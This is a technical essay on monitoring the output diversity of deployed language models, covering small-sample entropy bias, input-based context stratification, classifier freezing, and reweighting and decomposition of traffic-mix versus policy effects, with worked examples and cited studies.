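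Jalali and colleagues had Llama 2 write 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures. Between the lowest temperature, 0.4, and the highest, 1.3, Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.4 to 49.6 (9%) and Conditional-RKE from 41.5 to 48.5 (17%). Both scores rose as expected, but the increases are small for such a large change in temperature, so a modest narrowing of a deployed model could be hard to detect.

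*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) used the same scores to compare models with their training data. Wu and Farnia took three-token openings from the training data of three open model families, and compared the next two tokens in the data with the two that the model wrote. Both sides had the same openings, so the input mix could not differ. With 20,000 pairs, the conditional Vendi score was 339 for the OLMo model's training data, 297 for the model's continuations with ordinary sampling, and 219 when the model always chose the most likely next token. The models scored lower than their training data in all three families.

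A model that always picks the most likely token produces only one continuation for each opening, so its true H(Y|X) is zero and its effective number is 1. The score of 219 must come entirely from differences between openings that the kernel counts as partly alike. A kernel score on paired samples is therefore closer to H(Y|C) than to H(Y|X), and it does not estimate how many different responses a user could get to one prompt.

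### Why small samples look less diverse

Wu and Farnia's scores kept rising as the sample grew from 5,000 pairs to 20,000. They prove that the expected estimate of conditional entropy never falls as the sample grows and never exceeds the true value. The same holds for the plain entropy of output types under the usual "plug-in" estimate, which puts the observed shares into the entropy formula. By chance, some types are more common in the sample than in the traffic and others are rarer or missing, and on average these differences lower the estimate.

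The size of the loss follows from a short calculation. If a type has true share p, its observed share in a sample of N varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N. Its term in the entropy formula, −p ln p, has a second derivative of −1/p. Half the second derivative times the variance gives an average loss of (1 − p)/(2N). Summed over all K types, the loss is about

(K − 1) / (2N) nats,

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

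With 32 types, the entropy estimate is too low by about 0.02 bits in a sample of 1,000 and about 0.22 bits in a sample of 100. A team that cut its weekly sample from 1,000 to 100 would see an apparent fall in entropy of about 0.2 bits. If the 32 types were equally common, the estimated effective number of types would drop from 31.5 to about 27.

Very small samples also limit the entropy that can be measured, because N responses can show at most log₂ N bits. Sixteen responses to a prompt can show at most 4 bits, even if all of them differ. If the policy had 32 equally likely types of response, its true entropy would be 5 bits, but a set of 16 responses would show about 3.6 bits on average.

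Splitting the traffic into contexts makes the problem worse, because each context has its own loss. To calculate the total loss in conditional entropy, Wu and Farnia subtract the number of contexts from the number of combinations of context and output type that can occur, then divide the result by 2N. Suppose 50 contexts all produce the same 32 types in the same proportions, so the between-context information is zero. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, the pooled entropy is about 0.002 bits too low, but the average within-context entropy is about 0.11 bits too low. The difference looks like about 0.11 bits of between-context information.

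Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, found inflated information of this kind when they repeated a published study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is linked to the adjectives people use with it. Replacing the plug-in estimate with a better one cut the measured link from 20% of its possible maximum to 11% in Italian, and from 45% to 35% in Arabic. The link remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

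A demand shift can make the policy appear to narrow even within a single context. If a context with 32 types shrinks from 500 conversations in the weekly sample to 50, its measured entropy falls by about 0.4 bits although the policy has not changed.

### Corrections and equal sample sizes

The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2N) to the estimate. K is usually unknown, and counting only the observed types makes the correction too small. In the example with 16 responses and 32 types, the sample contains about 13 types on average, so the correction restores about 0.5 of the missing 1.4 bits.

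Other methods, including several surveyed in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013), estimate how much of the distribution the sample has missed. Coverage is the share of the distribution that belongs to types in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − f/N, where f is the number of types that occur exactly once and N is the number of responses. If ten responses fall into six types and four types occur once, the estimated coverage is 60%. Dividing six by 0.6 suggests ten types in all. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share by the coverage, then gives extra weight to types that a sample of that size would probably have missed. It fails when every response is a different type, because the estimated coverage is then zero.

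McCabe and colleagues combined this approach with a second estimate of the number of types, based on how strongly the responses imply one another. They tested it with five models on four sets of questions, using ten responses per question, a common number in that field. They measured error against an entropy computed from 100 responses and the model's own probabilities. The new estimator had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, its mean squared error was between 0.69 and 0.83, compared with between 1.64 and 2.04 for the plug-in estimate. But with a mean squared error of 0.75, a typical estimate is still off by about 0.87, or 1.25 bits if the logarithms are natural. Ten responses are too few to judge how diverse a model's answers to any single prompt are, and only an average over many prompts is likely to be useful.

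The best correction depends on sample size. Arora and colleagues tested six estimators besides the plug-in on word frequencies in five languages. Horvitz–Thompson was the most accurate below about 2,000 words, but in larger samples it overestimated so much that it became less accurate than the plug-in. The other five beat the plug-in at every size. Unlike the plug-in, which underestimates, some methods are too high on average even in small samples, such as Zhang and colleagues' estimate of overall output entropy. A team should therefore use the same estimator for all the periods it compares.

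The simplest safeguard is to compare samples of equal size within each context. If a context has 8,000 conversations in one week and 1,000 in the next, the team can draw 1,000 at random from the larger week, calculate the entropy, and average the result over many draws. Ecologists call this rarefaction and use it to compare the number of species in surveys of different sizes. If the distribution of outputs has not changed, both weeks' entropy estimates have the same expected bias, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

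If the distribution has changed, the errors don't fully cancel, because the estimate falls further below the true value in the more varied week. Suppose a policy goes from 32 equally common types to 16, a true fall in entropy of 1 bit. With 100 responses from each week, the measured fall is about 0.88 bits. Equal samples therefore remove false alarms due to sample size but understate real narrowing. Wu and Farnia's results show the same pattern, as the gap between training data and models generally widened when they added pairs.

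Average pairwise distance avoids this bias if it leaves out each response's distance to itself. Its expected value is then correct for any sample of two or more responses. Including those zero distances multiplies the average by (N − 1)/N for a sample of N responses, which makes it about 6% too low when N is 16.

### Response length

Longer responses can differ in more ways. Wu and Farnia's conditional score for OLMo, with ordinary sampling and eight-token openings, was 439 for 16-token continuations and 541 for 64-token ones. Distinct-3 tends to fall as responses get longer, because common phrases recur as the total text grows. An update that only shortened the assistant's answers could therefore look like narrowing on the conditional score and broadening on Distinct-3.

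A team can compare responses of similar length, or score only the first 100 tokens or so of each. Shorter answers may result from a policy change, so average length belongs on the chart next to diversity. Dividing surprise by the number of tokens, as Zhang and colleagues do, removes the most direct effect of length, but length still affects the score if the opening of a response is more or less predictable than the rest.

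Prompt length also matters. With 64-token continuations, lengthening the opening from 8 to 32 tokens shrank the average gap between OLMo and its training data from 50 to 28, because a longer opening leaves fewer plausible continuations. The longer prompts that Seegmiller and Preum found in later traffic could narrow responses in the same way.

### Duplicates and automated traffic

A single customer's script can noticeably lower a diversity figure. Suppose an assistant has 32 equally common output types, which gives an entropy of 5 bits, and a script then starts sending one request repeatedly and always gets the same type of output. If the script accounts for 20% of conversations, the entropy falls to about 4.6 bits and the effective number of types from 32 to about 24. Users also create duplicates when they press a "regenerate" button, and they may do so most often for the kinds of request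 the model handles badly.

Analysts can count each account's identical prompts once, or cap the number of conversations any account contributes. They have to apply the same rule in every period, and it helps to report the diversity estimate with and without the rule, since automated use can be a real part of demand. Removing duplicate outputs would be a mistake, because a narrowing model produces near-identical responses to different prompts.

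Repeated prompts give a rough check on H(Y|X), because they are the only part of a live log that contains several responses to the same input. However, they are unlikely to be typical, because short and popular requests repeat far more often than long ones.

### Intervals from whole users

A weekly figure needs an interval to show how much of a change could be due to chance. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample at random from the old one, with replacement, and recalculates the figure. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval.

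The team should draw whole users, each with all their conversations, or whole conversations if it cannot link them to users. Drawing single responses would make the interval too narrow, because responses in one conversation resemble each other, as do conversations by one user. Suppose each user contributes ten conversations, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of an output type's share is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be for independent conversations, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

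Overlapping samples also make results look too stable. Wu and Farnia report standard deviations of less than 1 over five runs of 20,000 pairs for OLMo, but they say they drew the samples from a pool of 30,000, so two samples would share about two thirds of their pairs. A gap of 41 between the training data and the model is far too large for the overlap to matter, but weekly changes in a deployed assistant may be much smaller.

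The bootstrap also repeats the small-sample bias, because it draws each new sample from one that already lacks some types. The recalculated entropies tend to fall below the original estimate, so the team has to correct the interval for that shift. Most of the shift cancels in the difference between two weeks with equally large samples. Users who were active in both weeks should enter or leave both new samples together, because their habits affect both entropy estimates.

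## Stratifying live traffic by context

With an interval, a team can judge whether a weekly change in diversity is too large to be chance. To find out whether the model or its users caused the change, the team can stratify the traffic by sorting conversations into contexts and measuring diversity separately in each one. The team defines the contexts from inputs alone and uses the same frozen classifier to assign each week's sampled conversations to them. The team then plots each context's diversity beside its share of traffic. If users switch from poems to tax questions, the shares change, whereas if the model starts to write much the same poem for everyone, diversity falls in the poetry context.

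### Choosing contexts from inputs

Anything the model receives before it answers can define a context: the text of the request, its language, the product it came through, an attached file, or a setting the user picked. A good context groups requests whose answers can vary in the same way.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight kinds of task, which could serve as a starting list of strata. The categories separate "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", which has one correct answer, from "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has many. Each category has its own definition of a meaningful difference between responses. Solutions to a maths problem differ if they use different methods, and pieces of creative writing differ if they have different plots, genres or settings. For a question with one correct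 answer, no difference counts as meaningful.

In a test of the definitions, 11 people judged whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, without seeing the categories. Language model judges that used the category definitions had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view. Embedding distance reached 0.78 overall, but only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer. The figures for single categories are rough because each had just 15 pairs, but they suggest that a fall in embedding distance means less for factual questions than for stories. A team can use a different measure in each context, as long as it doesn't compare scores across contexts.

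Each conversation also has to belong to exactly one context, or the traffic shares will not add up to 100%. Published taxonomies often allow several labels per conversation. For example, in one of the three collections of chat logs in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), 77% of conversations involved generating content, 34% retrieving information and 25% editing. The simplest rule is to classify a conversation by its first message.

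Grouping conversations by the context of their first message also helps because later messages are partly reactions to the model. If an assistant gives everyone a similar poem, more users may ask for another version, and the model's behavior will have caused those requests. Scoring only the first response avoids this problem but ignores most of a long conversation. A team can report later responses separately, still grouped by the context of the first message.

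Classifiers built to describe usage often use more than the user's input. Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT classifiers also use part of the conversation before the message they label. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied OpenAI's 24 topics to 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users, with a classifier that used the first five exchanges, including ChatGPT's answers. The extra text probably makes the topic labels more accurate, but it lets the model's behaviour influence which context a conversation is assigned to.

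### Why outputs cannot define the contexts

Suppose users send open-ended requests such as "write something for my sister's birthday". The assistant answers half of them with a poem and half with a story, and there are 16 equally common types of each. Then the policy narrows, and the assistant answers every request with a story.

| | Creative requests (defined by input) | Poems (defined by output) | Stories (defined by output) |
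|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 bits | 4 bits, half of responses | 4 bits, half of responses |
| After | 4 bits | No responses | 4 bits, all responses |

With the input-based context, the team sees diversity fall by 1 bit. With the output-based contexts, it sees no fall in diversity, only a move from poems to stories, and would wrongly conclude that users had lost interest in poetry when the model had narrowed.

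The output types in Anthropic's Economic Index are therefore suitable for measuring what the model produces, but not for defining contexts. For example, in one Anthropic analysis, a classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than in its chat products. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more on the same tasks and the rest to a different mix of output types. This method is sensible for comparing two products, but in a comparison of two model versions it would count a change in the mix of outputs as a difference in demand, even if the new model had caused it.

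Clusters of whole conversations have the same weakness. *Urania* (2025), a paper on analysing chatbot use without exposing private data, describes earlier systems that group conversations by embeddings or short summaries. If responses to different requests become more alike, the conversations move closer together and may end up in one cluster.

Clustering only the prompts solves that problem, provided the team doesn't repeat the clustering every week. A method such as k-means, which divides the data into a chosen number of compact groups, sets its boundaries based on the current data. The three-context assistant has 1 bit of entropy for code, 2 for factual questions and 5 for creative writing. If creative requests grow, the algorithm may split them into poems and stories, and merge code with factual questions to keep the number of groups at three. Poems and stories then have 4 bits each.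 If code and factual questions are equally common, their merged group has 2.5 bits. The chart no longer has a 5-bit context, although every kind of request still gets the same range of answers.

### Freezing the classifier

A frozen classifier has a fixed model version, instructions, list of contexts and threshold for accepting a label. If the classifier is a language model from an outside provider, the team needs a version that will not change or disappear without notice. *Dataset Signatures* is a useful example of documentation because it names the model that assigned the labels, states a confidence threshold of 0.7, and reports running the taxonomy's published code without modification.

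That study then analysed only conversations with accepted labels. Dropping the rest would be risky in weekly monitoring, because a classifier is most likely to be unsure about new kinds of request. Grouping these conversations under an "unassigned" context keeps them on the chart. If that context's share grows, the list of contexts is going out of date.

Even a frozen classifier makes mistakes, and a few of them can distort the measured entropy of a context with little variety. Suppose 5% of the conversations in the factual context are misfiled creative requests. The context's entropy is then about 2.44 bits instead of 2. If creative requests become rarer and the misfiled share drops to 2.5%, the entropy falls to about 2.24 bits. The factual context appears to have narrowed by 0.2 bits, although neither the policy nor the classifier has changed. People therefore need to check a fresh sample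 of labels periodically, especially after a large change in traffic.

Frozen contexts also cannot adapt to new uses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella dealt with this by keeping OpenAI's topics for comparison and running a separate clustering for each country to find what the topics missed. A monitoring team can similarly cluster recent prompts every few months, decide whether the list needs a new context, and relabel older conversations with the revised classifier so that the chart has no break.

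### What separate contexts showed in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 models 15 tasks, which are in effect contexts, and output diversity varies widely among them. The table shows the effective number of distinct responses per prompt on five of these tasks for the base model and two finished models, one of which reasons step by step before answering.

| Task | Base | Finished, direct answers | Finished, reasoning |
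|---|---|---|---|
| Story-writing | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Short news summaries | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Contested questions of value | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The finished models' stories have lost more than 60% of their effective number, but they are still more varied than the base model's maths answers. A shift in traffic towards stories can therefore hide even this much narrowing. Suppose the base model serves 10% story requests and 90% maths. Its average effective number per prompt is 0.1 × 6.9 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 2.58. If the finished reasoning model then replaces it and the shares reverse, the average becomes 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 2.47. A single chart would show only a small dip, even though diversity fell sharply in both contexts, as separate charts would show.

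Diversity can also rise in one context and fall in another after the same update. After DPO, the preference-based training stage, the average distance between the direct-answer model's answers to a maths problem rose from 0.105 to 0.141, while the average distance between its summaries of one news article fell from 0.223 to 0.075. With equal traffic in the two contexts, their average would drop from 0.164 to 0.108, and the team couldn't tell from that figure alone that diversity had risen on the maths problem.

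Separating traffic by context also helps a team decide whether a fall in diversity matters. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average distance among all 16 responses to a prompt and among only the correct ones. If the distance among correct responses falls, the model is using fewer of its good answers. Any further fall in the overall distance comes from losing wrong answers, which is usually an improvement. Narrowing among correct answers made up 57% to 64% of the fall on maths tasks and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

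These percentages are less certain than they look. For the finished reasoning model on short programming exercises, the stated figure is 38%, but the paper's diversity scores imply about 65%. Measuring the distance among correct responses also requires at least two of them, so each model's score covers only the prompts it answered correctly at least twice. On HumanEval, the base model solved 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the finished models solved more than 95%. The base model's score therefore covers at most 23 problems, probably among the easiest. This means the input mix differs between the models being compared, even in a laboratory study.

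A model can also converge on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the finished reasoning model was right 8.6% of the time with a single response. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of its 16 responses, accuracy was 6.9%. Accuracy should therefore be charted with diversity for contexts with checkable answers. Stories, advice and contested questions usually have no answer key, so people have to judge whether the lost responses were worth having.

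### When prompts shift inside a context

Even a well-chosen context contains many different prompts, and both terms in the earlier identity H(Y|C) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y|C) depend on which prompts those are. Diversity within a context can therefore fall even when the policy and the context's share of traffic are constant, an effect called residual mixing.

OpenAI's topics for ChatGPT are so broad that they can hide changes in what users ask. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that "Seeking Information" covers questions about symptoms, celebrities and the law. Clustering by country, they also found uses that the standard topics group with others, including translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. If one of these uses grew and another in the same topic shrank by the same amount, the topic's share of traffic would stay the same.

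Suppose half the questions in an information context are medical and lead to 16 equally common types of answer, and the other half are trivia and lead to 4 other equally common types. The entropy of the answer types is 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 bits, where the first bit comes from the split between medical and trivia answers. If medical questions shrink to 10% of the context, the entropy falls to about 2.67 bits and the effective number of types falls from 16 to about 6.4. A developer could take this drop as a sign that the model has narrowed, even though it still answers each kind of question as it did before.

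How much prompts affect output diversity depends on which feature a team measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divided the variance in creative outputs among prompts, models and repeated sampling from one model. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, meaning the quantity of output, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. A shift in prompts could therefore substantially change the spread of originality within a context but barely change the spread of fluency.

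To test for residual mixing, a developer can split the context further and compare each part's diversity over time. In the information context, the developer would find that medical questions still had 4 bits of entropy and trivia questions 2, so the fall came from a change in what users asked. If diversity had dropped by a similar amount in both parts, a change in the policy would be more likely. Useful ways to split a context include by narrower topic, language, country, prompt length, whether the prompt specifies a format, and whether the account is new. Length and format are especially worth checking because Seegmiller and Preum found that both changed over time in real requests.

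Anthropic ran this kind of check when it compared Claude Code with the chat products. Opus, a more capable class of model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat conversations, so the difference in autonomy might have come from the model. Among conversations that used Sonnet, another class of Claude model, the gap shrank from 0.37 to 0.26 points. The product seems to matter even when the class of model is the same, though people may bring different tasks to Sonnet in each product.

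Further splitting can expose a shift in prompts, but it cannot prove that none remains. For example, medical questions might move from rare diseases to common colds, which only a finer split would reveal. If the splitting continued until every group held a single prompt, only H(Y|X) would be left, but a live log usually has just one response per prompt from which to estimate it. To completely remove the mixing of different prompts within groups, a team has to choose the prompts itself or send the same ones to both models.

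### The cost of finer contexts

Splitting traffic into more contexts leaves fewer conversations in each one, which makes the entropy estimates noisier. The standard error of an estimate is roughly the standard deviation of surprise divided by the square root of the number of conversations. The standard error of a change between two weeks is √2 times as large, because both weeks' estimates have errors. If the standard deviation is 1.5 bits in every context, a change in a context with 1,000 conversations a week has to exceed about 0.13 bits to pass the usual 5% test for chance. With 100 conversations a week, it has to exceed about 0.42 bits. Samples of 100 also lower the entropy estimate, as the section on finite samples explains.

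Testing more contexts also produces more false alarms. Even if the policy and the prompts stay the same, a 5% test raises a false alarm in one context out of 20 on average. The table shows the effect of dividing a weekly sample of 10,000 conversations equally among contexts, assuming that chance errors in different contexts are independent. In the last column, the risk of any false alarm across all contexts is limited to 5%, which requires a stricter test in each context.

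| Contexts | Conversations in each | Chance of a false alarm in a week | Change needed, separate tests | Change needed, shared 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 10 | 1,000 | 40% | 0.13 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 100 | 100 | 99% | 0.42 bits | 0.74 bits |

With 100 contexts, a developer must either accept about five false alarms a week or miss any loss of diversity smaller than about three quarters of a bit. In a context where all types are equally common, a loss of that size means 40% of the types have disappeared. Roughly ten broad contexts seem better for the weekly chart, with finer splits only when one of them shows a change.

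The team should list the finer splits in advance, because with enough ways to divide the data, someone will eventually find one that makes an unwelcome fall disappear. Drawing fresh samples from both weeks before investigating also helps, because a fall due to chance has about a 2.5% probability of passing the same test again in the same direction.

Rare contexts need larger samples than their share of traffic would provide. A language with 1% of conversations gets only about 100 in a random sample of 10,000, so a team that cares about it can sample it at a higher rate. The traffic shares then have to come from a separate random sample. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella left out months with fewer than 20 conversations when they tracked the shares of different uses. Measuring diversity needs a much higher minimum because of the small-sample bias.

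### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions increased again with GPT-5.4. When OpenAI separated this traffic by the personality users had selected, it found that the mentions were especially common with one called "Nerdy".

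This setting added a system prompt with an instruction to use playful language. Responses generated under it made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Users choose the setting before they get a response, so it is a context defined by the input.

The concentration helped OpenAI decide where to look, but it could also arise if people who choose a nerdy personality ask about fantasy games more often. OpenAI's check of the training process is stronger evidence against that explanation because it compared outputs from the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them.

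The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy setting, which a developer who monitored only that setting would have missed. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only to samples with it. OpenAI suggests that the habit reinforced itself because outputs containing the words were used as examples in later supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that setting.

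The total number of mentions would have been misleading in a different way, because it can fall without any change to the model's weights. Mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March. Going by the shares above, moving all Nerdy users to ordinary responses would by itself cut mentions across ChatGPT by about two thirds. The rate in the rest of the traffic would not change, and a developer who charted that traffic separately would see that the habit was still there.

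In this case, OpenAI tracked how often a word appeared, which does not measure diversity. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 mentioned a goblin and that share rose by 175%. If responses were sorted only by whether they mentioned a goblin, entropy would rise from 0.011 to 0.027 bits because a rare type had become more common. Goblins may have replaced a wider range of metaphors, which would be narrowing, or they may have appeared in sentences that previously had no metaphor. To tell which, OpenAI would have to count the different metaphors in each context before and after the change.

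## Reweighting live traffic to a reference mix

Separate charts for ten contexts show a developer where diversity has changed, but they don't give a single measure of whether the model as a whole has narrowed. Standardisation combines the ten results into one figure that does not change when only the traffic shares change. The team chooses a reference mix, a fixed set of weights on the contexts, and calculates each week what diversity would have been if requests had arrived in those proportions.

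Demographers have long used this kind of reweighting to compare death rates. A town of pensioners has more deaths per head than a town of students, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. To compare the towns fairly, demographers apply each town's age-specific death rates to the same age distribution. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the method to a dispute in London in the winter of 1843–44. Chadwick had compared districts by average age at death. Within a month Neison, an actuary, objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, and proposed calculating what each district's average would have been with the age distribution of London as a whole.

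### Combining the outputs before measuring them

For output diversity, the calculation has three steps. The team estimates π(y|c), the share of each output type y within context c. It then combines these distributions using the reference weights r(c):

p_ref(y) = Σ r(c) π(y|c).

Finally, it computes the entropy of the combined shares. This is the reference-mix marginal, the diversity of all outputs pooled at the reference mix. In *Reweighting*, Giesecke and Jann describe the same order of work in economics, where analysts first build the distribution that one group would have had with the other group's characteristics, then compute any statistic from it, such as a Gini coefficient.

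The team could also calculate each context's entropy first and then average the entropies with the same weights, which gives conditional diversity at the reference mix. This differs from the entropy of the pooled, reweighted outputs by the between-context information, so the two figures detect different changes.

The average falls only when outputs narrow inside contexts. It misses cross-context convergence, which shows up only in the marginal.

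The marginal reflects both kinds of change, but they can cancel. Suppose two equally weighted contexts both produce the same four types of output in equal proportions, so the marginal and the average are both 2 bits. A new policy then gives two of the types only to the first context and the other two only to the second. The average drops to 1 bit because users in either context now get half the variety, but the marginal is still 2 bits. Both figures come from the same estimates, so a team can chart them together without extra measurement. If it has room for only one, the average is closer to what a single user experiences.

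### The four combinations of mix and policy

The same arithmetic can show how much of a past change came from the policy and how much from the mix. In the earlier case, creative requests grew from 25% to 50% of traffic as code's share fell, creative outputs shrank from 32 types to 8, and pooled entropy stayed at 3.75 bits. The logs cover only the old mix with the old policy and the new mix with the new policy. To calculate the other two combinations, the team applies each period's traffic shares to the other period's output distributions.

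| | Old policy | New policy | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | 3.75 bits | 3.25 bits | −0.5 bits |
| New mix | 4.75 bits | 3.75 bits | −1.0 bits |
| Mix effect | +1.0 bits | +0.5 bits | |

The flat pooled figure therefore hides a policy effect. Creative requests lost 2 bits of entropy, while the entropy of other requests did not change. Creative requests made up a quarter of the old mix and half of the new one, so the policy effect is −0.5 bits at the old mix and −1 bit at the new one. Averaging over the two mixes gives a policy effect of −0.75 bits and a mix effect of +0.75 bits, which add up to the observed change of zero.

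The discrepancy between the two policy effects is the interaction:

3.75 − 4.75 − 3.25 + 3.75 = −0.5 bits.

It arises because the context that lost variety also gained traffic. Here it equals the 2-bit loss multiplied by the 25-point rise in the creative share.

Analysts have disagreed about how to assign the interaction. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that one common scheme in economics gives all of it to one factor or the other, and that this choice can change the results considerably when the interaction is large. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes one such scheme, which changes the composition first and then measures the change in rates at the new composition. In the example, this gives +1.0 for the mix and −1.0 for the policy. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which breaks down changes in jobs'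 exposure to AI, keeps the interaction as a third term in its main results and splits it equally in an appendix. In the example, the three-term version gives −0.5 for the policy, +1.0 for the mix and −0.5 for the interaction.

The equal split goes back to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 divided the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to age-specific rates and a part due to age structure. Keiding and Clayton stress that she treated the two populations symmetrically, with neither as the standard. With h(c) for the entropy of context c and w(c) for its traffic share, her formula becomes

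change = Σ [h_new(c) − h_old(c)] × [w_old(c) + w_new(c)] / 2 + Σ [w_new(c) − w_old(c)] × [h_old(c) + h_new(c)] / 2.

The first sum is the policy effect. Only the creative context contributes to it, with −2 × 0.375 = −0.75 bits. The formula is exact for the weighted average of context entropies, as it is for a death rate, which is also a weighted average. Marginal entropy is not a weighted average, so the team has to calculate the four cells to decompose it. The two methods agree here because the between-context information is 1.5 bits in every cell.

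*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) later extended the idea to more causes and other statistics. Its method splits a system into mechanisms, each of which turns inputs into a distribution over one variable. It replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and records how much each replacement changes a chosen summary of the final distribution, such as its entropy. The amounts depend on the order of replacement, so the method averages them over all orders. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With only a mix and a policy there are two orders, and the averages are again +0.75 and −0.75.

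Swapping more mechanisms between time windows lets an analyst ask more specific questions, such as whether a new system prompt or a new retrieval index narrowed the outputs. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes this kind of swapping for deployed machine learning systems. The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism and reaches 32 with five.

Averaging the policy effect across the old and new mixes can also hide changes in the policy. Suppose a new policy doubles the code outputs from 2 types to 4 and halves the creative ones from 32 to 16. The policy effect is +0.25 bits at the old mix and −0.25 bits at the new one, so the average is zero even though the policy has changed in two of the three contexts. A developer should therefore check both rows of the table, and the effect in each context, before trusting an average.

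A context can strongly influence what the model produces and still contribute nothing to the mix effect on diversity, if its share of traffic stayed the same. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives a similar example about poverty, in which race may strongly predict who is poor, while changes in a country's racial composition do little to explain why its poverty rate moved between two years.

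A team that has full records only for the old period can make the comparison with half of the table. It applies the old output distributions to the new traffic shares, which gives an expected entropy of 4.75 bits, and compares that with the observed 3.75. The team needs only the share of each context and the pooled outputs from the new period. This method is related to what demographers call indirect standardisation and has the same main weakness. Results from different weeks are not comparable, because each week's comparison uses that week's own mix.

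### Weights for single responses

A team can also weight each response and calculate weighted shares of the output types, instead of combining distributions. The weight is the reference share of the response's context divided by its live share. To bring the new traffic back to the old mix, each code response gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, each factual response 1, and each creative response 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. The entropy of the weighted shares equals the reference-mix marginal entropy from the three-step method.

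Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. It requires the share of each combination of features in the reference mix, which a team may not have kept. *balance* (2023), the paper on a software package for weighting survey data, also covers raking, which needs only the shares for each feature separately. If a team knows last year's shares by language and by topic, but not for each pairing of the two, it can adjust the weights to match languages, then topics, then languages again, until the weights barely change. The result matches the reference mix on language and on topic, but may still have the wrong share of, say, Spanish coding requests.

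Weights can also go below the level of contexts. The ideal weight for a prompt x is

p_ref(x) / p_live(x),

its probability in the reference traffic divided by its probability in the live traffic. Nobody knows either probability, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The team trains it to tell live prompts from reference prompts, using equally many of each. If p is the classifier's probability that a given prompt is a live one, the weight is (1 − p) / p. A prompt that looks 80% likely to be live gets a weight of 0.25, and one that looks 20% likely gets a weight of 4. With unequal numbers of prompts, all the weights are off by the same factor, which cancels when the team calculates shares. The classifier must see only the inputs, for the same reason that outputs cannot define contexts.

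Labour economists have used reweighting in this way since DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux applied it to wages in 1996. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018) refined the method. Their first step uses reweighting to split a change in the wage distribution into a composition effect, due to who is working, and a wage structure effect, due to how the labour market pays them. The wage structure effect corresponds to the policy effect.

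For embeddings, every pair of responses gets the product of its two weights:

Q_ref = Σ w_i w_j d_ij / Σ w_i w_j,

where d_ij is the distance between responses i and j, and both sums leave out each response's pairing with itself. In the three-context example, the unweighted pooled distance rose from 0.857 to 0.922 although the policy had narrowed. At the old mix it falls from 0.857 to 0.852, which is the right direction but a tiny change. Averaging the distances within contexts, with the same reference weights, gives a clearer drop from 0.680 to 0.656.

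### What the weights cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, since a few responses count for a lot. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Suppose the new week's sample has 10,000 responses: 2,500 with a weight of 2, 2,500 with a weight of 1, and 5,000 with a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to 13,750, so n_eff is 10,000² / 13,750, or about 7,273. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change n_eff, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes.

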